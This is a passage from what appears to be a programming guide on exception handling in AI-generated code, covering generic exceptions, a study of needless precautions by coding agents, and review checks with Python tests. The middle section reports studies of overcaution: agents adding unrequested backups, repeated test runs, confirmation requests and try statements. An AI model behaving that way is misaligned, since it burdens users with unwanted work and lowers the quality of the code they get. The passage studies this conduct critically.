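A function can also make failures harder to handle by raising the wrong type of exception. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and examined the code with SonarQube, an analysis tool. One of the most common warnings for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B was that the code raised a generic exception instead of a specific one.

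Raising a generic `Exception` is a different fault from catching every exception, but it can lead to it. If `split_bill` used `raise Exception("bad headcount")`, `charge_table` would have to write `except Exception` to catch it, and that would also catch the error caused by a misspelled variable name.

Actual bugs in exception handling were uncommon. They made up 12 to 17 percent of all bugs, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4, that is about 71 bugs in 4,442 programs. The three researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. Their results show that generated code contains these bugs, but they don't show that models are worse than people, because the researchers didn't analyse human code.

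### Too much handling

Some programmers complain that newer models put `try` statements around everything. One source is an October 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites. Karpathy wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and wondered what laboratories were doing to them during reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards good results. This is one person's impression, and the small models from 2024 that Li and colleagues tested used `try` no more often than human programmers did.

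ParanoiaEval tests a broader version of the complaint. Each of its 200 tasks comes in two versions that differ in a single fact. In one version, the fact makes a precaution unnecessary, for example because the program can easily recreate a file that an agent might want to back up. The other version omits or reverses the fact. Luo and colleagues counted how often agents took the precaution even though the fact made it unnecessary.

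| Model | All needless precautions | Precautions against something that can't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 42.7% |

The evidence that newer models are worse is mixed. Sonnet 5 took needless precautions twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, but all three GPT-5.6 models did so less often than GPT-5.5. The figures include backups, repeated test runs and requests for confirmation, so they don't show how often agents wrote unnecessary `try` statements. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, though its verdicts matched human experts' verdicts in 96.5 percent of 200 runs.

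Opus 5 took by far the most needless precautions. It also had the highest foresight score in Foresight-SWE, which doesn't penalise unnecessary checks. Both results could come from the same cautious tendency, although one model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

Ordinary tests rarely reveal needless precautions, since 92.7 percent of the runs that contained them still completed the task. But when twenty developers rated a sample of completed runs without knowing which model had produced them, they gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5 and the others 3.85. They would have accepted 38 percent of the runs with needless precautions without changes, compared with 78 percent of the others.

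When the request stated how much checking was wanted, the share of agent runs with excessive checking fell from 78.5 to 26.4 percent. When the facts showed that a failure couldn't happen, the share fell only from 39.2 to 30.2 percent. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of risk. Another possible reason is that limits on checking were in the request, while evidence that a failure couldn't happen was usually in the project's files.

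Such facts are therefore worth putting in the request, for example "the till never sends a headcount below 1". The owner may still want the guard clause in `split_bill`, because it takes only two lines and protects the function if someone later calls it from a website. But a `try` statement around arithmetic that can't fail would catch only programming mistakes, which someone ought to see.

### Acceptance checks

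Before accepting the code, a reviewer can make three checks. No study has tested them as a set, but each targets a fault described above.

**Every decision has its own test.** Tests for a boundary decision should include a value on each side. For `split_bill`, these are headcounts of 0 and 1, and the tests should also include −2 because the original code treated it differently from 0.

**Every handler should name a specific exception.** The reviewer can search the change for `except` and ask which line could raise that exception and what this function can do about it. If nobody can name such a line, the handler should be removed. `except Exception` may be reasonable in `close_evening`, so that a failure on one table doesn't stop the restaurant from closing the other forty, but the function should then log the full error and finish with a list of the tables that failed.

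**No failure ends in a success value.** Empty lists, zeros, None and "ok" all deserve suspicion when they appear inside a handler. Reading the code may not be enough, because the value can look harmless until another function uses it. It is better to cause the failure on purpose and check what the rest of the program records:

```python
def test_bad_headcount_leaves_table_unpaid():
    table = Table(total_cents=100, guests=0)
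    charge_table(table)
    assert table.status != "paid"
```

The test passes with the guard clauses, because `split_bill` raises a ValueError and `charge_table` marks the table as "needs checking". It fails with the version that catches every exception, because `charge_table` receives an empty list, charges nobody and marks the table as paid.
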